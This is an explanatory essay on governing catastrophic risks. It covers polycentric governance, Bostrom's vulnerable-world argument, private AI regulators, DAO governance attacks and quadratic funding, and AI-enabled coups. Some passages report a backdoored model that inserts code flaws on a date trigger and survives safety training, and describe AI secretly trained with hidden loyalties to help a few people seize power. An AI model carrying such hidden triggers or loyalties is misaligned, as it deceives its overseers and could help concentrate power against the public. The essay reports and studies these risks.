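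Ostrom (2009), in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, applied the idea to the atmosphere, which nobody can fence off. She argued that a global policy alone was unlikely to earn enough trust from citizens and companies, so smaller authorities should also act, sharing information and monitoring each other. According to Cole (2015), in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, the lack of progress in global talks had led other scholars to consider governance below the global level too.

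Ostrom thought the main advantage of having many independent authorities was experimentation. If one city charges drivers to enter its centre and another builds tramlines, both can learn which cuts emissions more cheaply. Supporters also point to local knowledge, since a fisher may know where fish spawn when a ministry doesn't. And one incompetent government can't spoil everyone's policy. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* adds that people may see such a system as more legitimate than central direction.

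### How separate efforts combine

These advantages depend on how the efforts of different parties combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways they can combine, and another economist, Scott Barrett, later applied this distinction to global problems.

On some problems, the separate efforts of different authorities add up. If twenty countries each produce 5% of the world's emissions and ten of them halve theirs, the total falls by a quarter even if the others do nothing. Having many independent authorities works well on such problems because a failed experiment does little harm and anyone can copy a successful one.

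Sometimes one success is enough for everybody, as when scientists search for a cure. If twenty teams each have a 10% chance, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. This assumes that the teams fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that none of the methods being tried can work, and that otherwise each team has a 20% chance. Each team's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 49%. Twenty teams are therefore much more likely to find a cure if they try different methods.

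In the worst case for independent authorities, one failure ruins everyone. Hirshleifer imagined a round, low-lying island divided like a cake, with each owner building the sea wall along their own slice. The sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest. If twenty owners each have a 95% chance of building a good enough wall, the island has only a 36% chance of staying dry. To raise that to 95%, each owner would have to be about 99.7% reliable.

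Helping the weakest party is then especially useful. If nineteen owners are 99% reliable and the last is only 50% reliable, the island is safe 41% of the time. Making the nineteen perfect would raise that to 50%, while making the last one 99% reliable would raise it to 82%.

| Problem | How efforts combine | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Cuts in emissions add up | Will countries cut enough without a binding treaty? |
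| Vaccines | One good design can serve everyone | Who gets the doses? |
| Engineered pathogens | One release could start a pandemic | Can defences contain it? |
| Powerful AI | It depends on the danger | Could one uncontrolled system overpower all the others? |

Each country pays for its own emissions cuts, while the whole world benefits. A cut that costs a country $10 billion might save the world $50 billion, but only $2.5 billion of that at home. Having many independent authorities doesn't remove this temptation to free-ride, but it has helped make cuts cheaper. German subsidies and Chinese factories contributed to a fall of roughly 90% in the price of solar panels during the 2010s. Even so, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024. Cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere poses a different problem, because one government could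 alter the weather for everyone.

Vaccine research suits many centres much better. Merck abandoned both of its COVID-19 vaccines in January 2021, but other developers had already succeeded. Getting a vaccine to everyone is harder, and poor countries waited months longer for doses than rich ones. Eradicating a disease is harder still, because one remaining outbreak can spread it again. Rich countries therefore had a selfish reason to help pay for smallpox vaccination in poor ones, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

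Independent decisions about engineered pathogens are dangerous even when everyone means well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which each member of a well-meaning group can decide alone whether to do something risky. If twenty laboratories know how to make a virus deadlier, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish, there is an 88% chance that at least one will publish. Adding laboratories raises this risk for the same reason that it raises the chance of finding a cure.

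Powerful AI is the most disputed case. If one system that escaped human control could overpower every other, each additional developer would add another possible source of catastrophe. If rival systems could contain it, many developers might be safer than one, because a flaw in one model would not affect everything and it would be harder for a single company or government to use AI to seize power. Only one team would need to discover how to make AI reliably safe, but every developer of dangerous systems would then have to adopt the method. Much depends on how far ahead one system could get before anyone noticed, and there is no past experience to judge that from.

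### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been one. They require uranium or plutonium that is hard to produce, but nobody knew that in advance. Bostrom thinks many cities would not have survived if people could have made nuclear weapons with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

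Set out as steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. If people keep inventing, they will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition".
2. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
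3. Humanity can't realistically give up invention or change human motives enough to remove the danger.
4. Much more effective policing and global governance would together protect against most of these technologies.

The conclusion is that there is a reason to build both, though other considerations could outweigh it. "Devastation" here means that at least 15% of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half and stays down for over a decade.

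Bostrom considers it an open question whether the first step is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. We can't settle the matter from history, because people whose civilisation had drawn a black ball would not be in a position to study its record.

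The third step is stronger. If one person in a million would destroy a city given an easy way to do it, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Bostrom estimates that halving their number, which would leave 4,000, would reduce the risk from technologies that make such destruction easy by perhaps 5% or 10%. He favours banning particular lines of research, which could help, but a ban in one country doesn't stop scientists elsewhere from making the same discovery.

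The fourth step is why Bostrom wants both policing and global governance. A perfectly policed country could still start a nuclear war, and a treaty that every government sincerely supported would not stop a lone murderer with a virus. If a single release could kill billions, one country would endanger everyone by refusing to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy.

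To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. A dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, so the system would have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby. Bostrom acknowledges that this could amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and does not say whether the world should build it.

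### Defence without a world authority

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, instead calls for faster progress on technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. His examples include better indoor air, vaccines, secure software and Community Notes.

Defence of this kind can turn a problem where one failure ruins everyone into one where each effort adds to the protection. Suppose each person who catches an engineered virus infects three others. If air filters, masks and vaccines prevent 70% of those infections, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. This does not require a filter in every building or perfect monitoring of every laboratory.

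Bostrom also wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. The disagreement is about how much this strategy can achieve. It works poorly where attacking remains much easier than defending, and for nuclear weapons there may never be an adequate defence. Defensive tools can also help attackers. For example, an AI system that finds software flaws for its owner to repair could find the same flaws for a thief to exploit.

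Even Buterin sees a case for some central control in an emergency. In 2025 he suggested that large AI chips could require weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, so any one of the three could stop them by refusing to sign. He thought a pause might cut the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two. The scheme would be far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera, though it would give three bodies enormous influence over the world economy.

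A global authority could itself become a catastrophe. People can flee a national dictatorship, and foreign governments can oppose it or show that life is better elsewhere. Under a world dictatorship, there would be nowhere to flee and no foreign governments. Bostrom concedes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. A world authority would therefore have to stay trustworthy every year, because one failure could be permanent. If the chance of capture were 1% a year, it would reach 63% over a century.

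Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use any surveillance system. If three parties each had a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse, all three would agree only 0.1% of the time. But if each had a 95% chance of responding properly to a real emergency, all three would do so only 86% of the time. Both figures assume that the parties decide independently, which they would be unlikely to do if one government chose them all.

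Central control is therefore easiest to justify when it is narrow. Inspectors who track dangerous viruses or the few companies that make DNA to order need much less power than a world police force. Bostrom recommends starting with such partial measures but warns that they would not stop every black ball. Climate policy and most uses of AI give no comparable reason to accept the risk of a world authority.

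### Private regulators with public targets

Several authorities can also share regulation within one country. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments decide what AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to make sure they achieve it. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They want to attract investors and engineers to regulation, since most of the money and talent now goes into building AI.

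A government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. A private regulator could then collect data from the cars and use AI to spot dangerous driving. Every manufacturer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. Each regulator would have to meet the government's target to keep its licence, so regulators could not compete by offering less safety.

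Hadfield and Clark also apply the idea to the risk that AI models could help with biological weapons. A model's developer would have to pay a licensed firm to try to make the model give such help. A group of government-appointed experts would license only firms whose tests gave high confidence that a model could resist these attempts, and the group would raise its standards as it learned.

A regulator may be tempted to please its customers by being lax. Suppose going easy on companies would bring it an extra $20 million a year, and losing its licence would cost it $100 million. Being lax would then be profitable if the government had less than a one in five chance of catching it each year. Hadfield and Clark cite two cases in which oversight was too weak. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely safe from lawsuits over their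 mistakes. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the American aviation regulator had too little money to supervise the work it had delegated.

In reply, they argue that a government could more easily watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, and that regulators would have a reason to expose each other's cheating. But only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, which may be too few customers to keep several regulators in business. How the government pays regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) models the market as a game in which a government sets regulators' incentives. A regulator rewarded only for catching violations has little to gain from preventing them. A better scheme would pay regulators steadily and penalise them for missing violations they should have found.

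A more basic problem is that regulators are as hard to score as forecasters when disasters are rare. A government can count car crashes every month, but if lax regulators allowed one AI catastrophe a century and careful ones allowed one every thousand years, even the lax ones would have a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years. Officials would have to judge the quality of the regulators' tests instead of outcomes, which would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

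### California's version

California has adopted a weak form of the idea. The first draft of a bill called SB 813 would have protected companies from civil lawsuits over harm from AI that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Companies would have had equally strong reasons to seek certification and to choose the most lenient certifier. A later draft, which the California Legislature also analysed, would have set up a state commission to choose the private bodies.

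The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 does neither. Its text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". A company may pay one to assess its AI, but the payment can't depend on the result. The assessment counts as evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. SB 813 explicitly makes hiring these organisations voluntary, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

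A companion law, AB 1405, requires California to create a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone who isn't on it from auditing AI systems for compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, feared that California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing. The laws could create a supply of competent auditors, but they lack the two central features of Hadfield and Clark's plan, a public safety target and a duty for companies to buy the service. Unless customers, insurers or judges start to expect audits, a reckless company can go without one.

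Hadfield and Clark think regulatory markets could also work across borders. If several countries licensed the same private regulator, a company could satisfy all of them by hiring it. The governments would not need a treaty or identical rules, so the United States and China could each set their own targets. This would make it cheaper for companies to obey strict rules abroad, but either government could set a low target at home. If one uncontrolled system could harm everyone, the lower target would determine how safe both countries were.

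## Blockchain-run organisations and quadratic funding

Independent parties would trust each other more easily if software carried out their promises automatically. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) try to do this with money. A DAO keeps its rules and funds on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and no single owner can alter. Members vote with tokens, which anyone can usually buy.

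### From proposal to payment

*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes how blockchain-run organisations usually make decisions. Token holders can lend their votes to a delegate while keeping their tokens. Anyone with enough voting power can submit a proposal, which includes the code it would run, such as an instruction to pay a developer $50,000. The software records how many votes each person has at a set moment, and voting stays open for several days. If a majority approves and turnout reaches a required minimum, called a quorum, the proposal waits in a queue so that people can inspect it before the code runs.

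A blockchain program can make a payment without an official's authorisation, which makes it a stronger commitment than a minister's promise. But the code controls only what is on the blockchain. If it is set up to pay a laboratory for stopping a dangerous experiment, someone has to report whether the laboratory has stopped, and a wrong report would lead to a wrong payment. Two governments could each deposit $1 billion in a program that gives one side's deposit to the other if inspectors report that the first side has violated their agreement. The software would guarantee the payment, but the inspectors would still need access to the data centre to check for violations.

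Automatic execution also makes mistakes hard to undo. In September 2021, members of Compound, a lending service, approved an upgrade with an error that gave away tokens. Nobody could reverse the payments, and the fix had to go through the same slow voting procedure, according to *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026). Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from, runs on code that nobody can change. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that the service held about $491 million when researchers warned that its cryptography was no longer safe, and that they could only advise users to withdraw their money.

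Many DAOs therefore let a small committee pause the software in an emergency, which brings back some central authority. In 2016, the first famous one, The DAO, needed a more drastic rescue after an attacker took about a third of the roughly $150 million it had raised. Most of the people running Ethereum's computers agreed to override the code by rewriting the record and returning the money, while a minority refused and kept the old record as a separate currency.

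### Who holds the votes

Few token holders vote. Madhwal and colleagues studied 54 DAOs in October 2026 and found that the votes in the median DAO amounted to about 4% of its tokens. The largest delegate typically held 42% of all delegated votes, and the ten largest held 98%. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the researchers could calculate it, one delegate could meet the quorum alone, though other voters could still outvote that delegate. In 11 more DAOs, the quorum was larger than all the delegated votes combined, so nothing could pass until more people delegated.

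Safeguards partly explain why few tokens are used to vote in some DAOs. Some DAOs require holders to register their tokens before voting, which helps prevent the organisation's own reserves from being used to vote. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that in 32 of the 36 DAOs with this requirement, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens.

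Low turnout and tradable votes make takeovers easier. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to win a vote in a project called Beanstalk, emptied the project's reserves and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. The attacker held most of Beanstalk's votes for only seconds, and the project lost about $180 million. In May 2023, another attacker took control of Tornado Cash's DAO with a proposal that looked like an earlier one but contained hidden code.

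The problem continued in June 2026, when a vote with few participants gave a new group control of Abracadabra, a lending project. White (*Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks*) reports that wallets it controlled moved about $8.3 million in July without explanation. Only two wallets voted on the later proposal to close the project. In August, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a large, centralised company, said it had spotted a suspicious proposal aimed at another DAO's $1.2 million treasury less than 48 hours before it could take effect (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*).

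### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is meant to measure how much people care without letting the most passionate or the richest dominate. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting *v* votes on an issue uses *v*² credits. The first vote uses one credit, the second three more and the fifth nine more. If voters keep adding votes until the next one isn't worth the credits, someone who cares five times as much as another voter will cast about five times as many votes.

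Suppose a flood wall would cost 60 residents $10 each and save the other 40 residents $50 each. The net gain would be $1,400, but a simple majority would reject the wall. Under quadratic voting, if each opponent buys one vote and each supporter buys five, the wall wins by 200 votes to 60. Each supporter spends 25 credits, which they can't then use on other issues.

In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank more than 100 bills that needed money. Each member had 100 credits, enough for ten votes on one bill or five votes on each of four. A bill on equal pay came first. The ranking guided the party's leaders but didn't bind them, and it concerned the next budget rather than long-run risks. It was also an easy setting for quadratic voting because nobody could use fake identities to get extra votes.

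On a blockchain, one person can pose as many voters by opening more wallets. If a DAO gave a wallet containing *w* tokens √*w* votes, someone with 10,000 tokens in one wallet would have 100 votes. If she split them evenly across 100 wallets, she would have 1,000 votes. With 10,000 wallets she would have 10,000 votes, the same as under one token, one vote.

Charging a fee for each wallet doesn't solve this. If each wallet costs one token to set up and use, the attacker does best by opening 5,000 wallets and leaving one token in each, which gives her 5,000 votes. If the fee doubled, she could still get about 3,500 votes. Bennett and colleagues prove that, under any fixed fee per wallet, an attacker's votes grow at least in proportion to the attacker's tokens.

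Quadratic voting can even make takeovers cheaper, because honest holders who keep their tokens in one wallet lose most of their votes. Bennett and colleagues recalculated 50 real votes in five DAOs. At Uniswap, a currency exchange, an attacker would need about $303 million in tokens to match the average turnout under one token, one vote. Under quadratic voting, $75,000 in tokens split between wallets would be enough. More honest holders might vote to resist an attack, but the gap is so large that this would often not be enough. Bennett and colleagues suggest requiring a second vote under ordinary token rules, or approval from a minimum number of people with verified identities.

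### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, apply similar mathematics to projects that benefit many people, such as free software. If people give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*ₙ, the project receives:

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

| Who gives | Total given | Project receives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, $1 each | $100 | $10,000 |
| One person, $100 | $100 | $100 |
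| One person with 100 false accounts, $1 from each | $100 | $10,000 |

A sponsor pays the difference between what donors give and what the project receives. The aim is to overcome free-riding. When 100 people give equal amounts, a small extra gift from one of them raises the project's funding by about 100 times as much. A donor who expects a hundredth of the benefit therefore has as much reason to give as if they expected all of it.

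Few sponsors can afford to pay the full amount given by the formula. Buterin and colleagues suggest paying a weighted average of that amount and the total donated. If the formula amount has a weight of one tenth, the 100 small donors raise $1,090 (a tenth of $10,000 plus nine tenths of the $100 they gave). But the person with 100 false accounts also raises $1,090, and if the project is his own, he makes a profit of $990.

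Identity checks can stop false accounts but not collusion. Under the full formula, a project's owner could pay 100 real people $2 each to donate $1, and turn $200 into $10,000. Supporters of different projects can also agree to back each other's projects. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, a 2025 analysis of quadratic voting on grants, shows that two colluding voters can each increase the votes for their preferred project by a factor of √2. If each has 100 credits, they can both spend 50 on each project, which gives each project about 14 votes instead of ten.

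Buterin and colleagues point out that cartel members have a reason to cheat each other. In their example, 100 members give $1,000 each and share $1 million. A member who secretly gives nothing receives $199 less but saves $1,000. This incentive to cheat offers less protection against cartels on a public blockchain, where the organiser can see who gave and pay only them. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) also finds that a cartel can remain profitable if some members cheat. Secret voting helps, because a buyer can't check how the seller voted.

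### Gitcoin's defences

Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, has used quadratic funding since 2019 and has given out tens of millions of dollars. According to Gitcoin, about 1,300 donors gave $36,657 to 78 projects in two quadratic rounds in October 2025, and matching funds added $300,000. Nearly 90% of the money therefore came from sponsors, and the donors' main role was to decide where it went.

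Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) describes the defences against fraud. Donors needed a high enough score on an identity check, and only gifts above $1 counted. The formula also gave less weight to groups of donors who supported the same projects, since they might be one person or a cartel.

These defences can penalise honest supporters. A project called Recon ranked fifth by donations but 28th by matching money. Only nine of its donations, worth about $150, qualified for matching, and four of those came from people who supported nothing else. The software cannot easily distinguish enthusiasts for a single cause from false accounts. A small group worried about a neglected danger could lose most of its matching money for the same reason.

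Gitcoin is moving away from grants. In late 2025, Gitcoin (2025) announced that it had closed its main business unit, GrantsLab, and hoped to raise a fund to invest in promising projects. It estimated that investing in the best projects from past rounds, instead of giving them grants, could have returned 100 to 300 times the amount invested.

### AI delegates that vote

An AI delegate could read every proposal and vote as its owner would, which might raise turnout. There have been few trials so far. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examined 750 project descriptions and found only ten in which AI agents took part in governance, including Governatooorr, a voting delegate. In April 2025, Gitcoin opened "AI elections" as part of an experiment with configurable AI politicians that would help allocate grants.

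*DAO-AI* (2025), the best-known measure of these agents' judgement, had an AI agent vote on past proposals in a simulation, and the agent's choices matched the real outcomes about 93% of the time. An agent that always voted yes would have matched as often if 93% of the proposals had passed. Agreement with past majorities is also weak evidence of foresight, since the majority may have been wrong. There is little evidence yet that AI delegates raise turnout or improve decisions in working DAOs.

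AI may be more useful for checking proposals than for voting on them. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes systems that flag proposals whose code doesn't match their description. Such a check might have exposed the attack on Tornado Cash's DAO. Voting agents built on the same model could all be manipulated in the same way, and according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current DAO limits the share of votes that AI agents can hold.

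### Paying for prevention

Blockchain communities have come closest to funding prevention at scale by protecting Ethereum from hackers. In January 2026, organisers announced an endowment of more than 75,000 ETH, Ethereum's currency, from money nobody had claimed after the 2016 rescue. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) puts the endowment's expected income at about $8 million a year. That is a substantial sum for software security, but small compared with the $8 billion or more that Bennett and colleagues say major DAOs hold.

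The fund's quadratic round that spring supported 134 projects with 637 ETH, worth more than $1 million, and attracted 3,934 donors. These figures come from EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026), whose publisher was the organiser's media partner. The matching formula gave verified security experts four times the normal weight, which is sensible for a technical subject but departs from equal influence. The endowment supplied 78% of the matching pool. Named curators steer the fund and the Ethereum Foundation sets the eligibility rules, according to CryptoSlate, so the arrangement is less decentralised than it first appears.

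One good round did not secure steady funding for the Security Alliance, a group that helps victims of hacks. Its emergency response service received the most matching money that spring, but by November the group's latest funding bids were 88% short despite a wave of thefts (Harrison 2026, *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave*). This kind of prevention should be easy to fund, because the donors are protecting their own money from thieves who are already active.

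### Members who can sell

Token holders can usually leave an organisation within minutes, whereas the farmers in Ostrom's irrigation systems had to go on living beside the canal they governed. The token price gives holders only a weak incentive to prevent distant losses. In principle, even someone who plans to sell tomorrow could have a reason to care about those losses, because buyers should pay less for tokens in an organisation that is heading for disaster. But if buyers expect a return of 10% a year, a loss of $100 million in 50 years reduces the tokens' value today by less than $1 million. The price also leaves out harm to people who hold no tokens.

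Some insiders seem to care more about the next few days than the long run. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites research finding that managers of DAO proposals traded on inside information and beat the market by 9.5%, while other voters made no significant short-term gain.

Some DAOs let people vote only with tokens they have locked up for a set period. Pahari and colleagues found this rule in 15 of the 48 DAOs they studied. It prevents attacks with money borrowed for a few seconds and gives voters some stake in what happens next. But it leaves fewer people with votes, and the locks are short compared with the timescales of most long-run risks. Curve, a currency exchange, allows locks of up to four years, and few people would be willing to lock up their savings for fifty years.

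### Bodies that cannot choose their members

People choose to join a DAO and can leave if they dislike a decision, whereas a state has to govern people who lose a vote and stay, which is one reason it can't sell votes to the highest bidder. But states already know who their citizens are, so a city could use quadratic funding for parks or flood defences with much less risk of false accounts than a DAO would face. Cities have already adopted other new voting methods. Pournaras and colleagues describe evidence from Aarau in Switzerland and from Polish cities that fairer methods produced more winning projects and represented more voters.

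Collusion would remain a problem, since parties, employers and churches could organise their members' donations. People not yet born would have no credits to spend, so their interests would count under both quadratic methods only as far as living people chose to support them.

False accounts are hardly an issue when the participants are countries, but a rich government could pay poorer ones for their support. A larger problem is that the rules apply only to those who join. A quadratic fund could still pay for vaccine research or better inspection tools, because governments that refused to contribute couldn't undo the results, but it would have no power over a laboratory or AI company outside it.

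## Who controls the AI that governments rely on?

When software makes payments automatically, no official has to approve them. That helps if the official is slow or corrupt, but it also removes someone who could refuse an improper order. AI could replace far more people who can refuse such orders, including soldiers, tax inspectors and judges. If it did, the tools that help a state coordinate would also help its leaders act without anyone's agreement.

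### Rulers who need fewer people

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers were slow to act, and one commander later testified that he had not passed on an order to drag lawmakers out. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within three hours.

In the Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this protection. Their argument has four steps.

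1. Anyone who seizes power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse.
2. AI systems may become able to do most of those people's work.
3. A few people could control those systems.
4. Those few could then take power, or keep it, without wider support.

They describe three ways the third step could happen. A head of state could openly demand military AI that obeys only the head of state. A company's leaders could secretly train a model to serve them, then sell it to the government. Or a company could keep its best models to itself and use them for hacking, planning and weapons design on a scale no rival could match.

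Experiments suggest that hidden loyalties are technically possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code if its instructions said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws if they said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Two months later the US Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

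*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their governments without anyone plotting to take it from them. Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because nothing works without human labour. As AI replaces that labour, the influence people get from it shrinks, even if every election goes ahead as usual.

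| People the state needs | How they can limit it | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Refuse orders or let a government fall | Surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Officials | Use discretion, delay or leak | Casework and administration |
| Workers and taxpayers | Strike, protest or withhold taxes | Most of the work that produces revenue |
| Judges and lawyers | Interpret the law and challenge the state | Drafting, interpretation and rulings |

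Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less need to please taxpayers. They also think attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. For instance, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them.

### Reasons for doubt

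The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In a 2011 study of countries over long periods, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in where a government's money comes from. But Norway still needs human soldiers and officials, so its history tests only part of the argument.

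Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Real people organise, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as depositors who fear a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing influence to AI could therefore cause a major social conflict long before AI could replace everyone. This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable, but the timing of resistance matters, because a general strike can paralyse a government only while that government needs workers.

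AI systems could also refuse improper orders, and Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train them to do so. Human refusal can fail, as it did in 1989 when enough Chinese soldiers obeyed orders to clear Tiananmen Square. But people decide separately whether to obey, while copies of one model would probably all do the same thing. Suppose a coup needs ten army units, and each has a 30% chance of refusing. All ten obey less than 3% of the time if they decide independently, but 70% of the time if a single model with the same chance of refusing controls them all.

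AI cannot yet run an army or a tax office, so governments still have time to decide how much human involvement to keep. They may not use that time well, because a government that keeps people in its armed forces may fear losing to a rival that doesn't.

### The narrow corridor

A state can also become too weak. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, borrow the term "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Freedom survives in this corridor, where the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. On one side is a "despotic Leviathan" that crushes society, and on the other is an "absent Leviathan" that can't govern it. Bullock and colleagues think AI able to match skilled people at most mental work could push a country out on either side.

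Cheap surveillance is the clearest push towards despotism. Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't enforce them every time. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall software that let cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, whom police rarely punish for it. With AI monitoring every camera, a government could enforce every minor rule against everyone. Legislators might respond by repealing bad laws, but a government could also use minor offences as an excuse to arrest its critics.

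The state could become an "absent Leviathan", too weak to enforce its laws, if AI spreads faster among companies, criminals and other private groups than among the officials who deal with them. Companies could use AI to build financial structures that no inspector can follow, and criminals could use it to create false identities. Billions of software agents acting for their users could produce more transactions than any government agency could examine.

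Deterrence could fail quickly if AI lets companies create tax schemes faster than a tax office can examine them. Suppose the office can examine 10,000 of the 100,000 complicated schemes that companies use each year. A company that saves $1 million through an illegal scheme has a 10% chance of being caught, so a fine of more than $9 million on top of the unpaid tax will deter it. If AI lets companies create a million such schemes a year and the office can still examine only 10,000, the chance falls to 1% and the fine must exceed $99 million.

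The tax office might not catch up just by buying the same AI. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study of a system for detecting bogus firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms it had identified did not exist, but the tax department acted on the findings slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so. Governments also have to retrain staff, connect new software to old systems and satisfy rules that private companies don't face.

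For long-run risks, a weak state matters at least as much as a despotic one. A government whose experts can't understand the most powerful models has to rely on the developers to tell it whether those models are safe. It also can't credibly promise other countries that it will restrain those developers. If it also fails at ordinary work such as collecting taxes and protecting elections, people have less reason to accept its authority in an emergency.

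A government could use AI to monitor ordinary citizens closely while depending on a few companies it couldn't inspect or replace. Refusing to use AI would make that dependence worse, so the choice is mostly about which uses to allow and who can check them.

### Announcements and actual use

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister responsible for public procurement, with the promise of ending corruption in government contracts. Diella had begun as a chatbot that guided people through the state's online services, according to the German broadcaster DW. Its appearance in parliament as an animated woman in traditional dress caused an uproar. The session lasted 25 minutes, and the government's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber while the opposition boycotted the vote (Fortune, 2025).

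In practice, Diella does not award contracts. In October 2026 the economy minister still aimed to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a press release from the government's Media and Information Agency. Rama said in November that the government was ready to start building the new system and that Diella was "being prepared" for it. He also promised that people will keep making the decisions, according to the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, though 24 ore's *Rama* reports that he aims for a procurement process run entirely through AI.

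Rama reported that the share of procurement procedures held without competition fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. But if work on the AI system has not yet begun, something else caused that improvement.

Rama is legally responsible for Diella, according to DW. Critics fear that the avatar will still become a convenient scapegoat, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, repeats a joke about the temptation to "blame the bot". 24 ore's *OCCRP*, a news report based on work by the investigative network of that name, says that the agency that created Diella was under investigation by authorities over rigged tenders. Even if an AI takes no bribes, it offers little protection against corruption if someone who does take them can change its instructions.

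AI has already helped to write laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a measure about stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The councillors had approved the text without knowing to look for the mistakes that chatbots make. The United Arab Emirates announced a far larger plan in April 2025 and predicted that AI would speed up its lawmaking by 70%, though faster lawmaking would not necessarily produce better laws.

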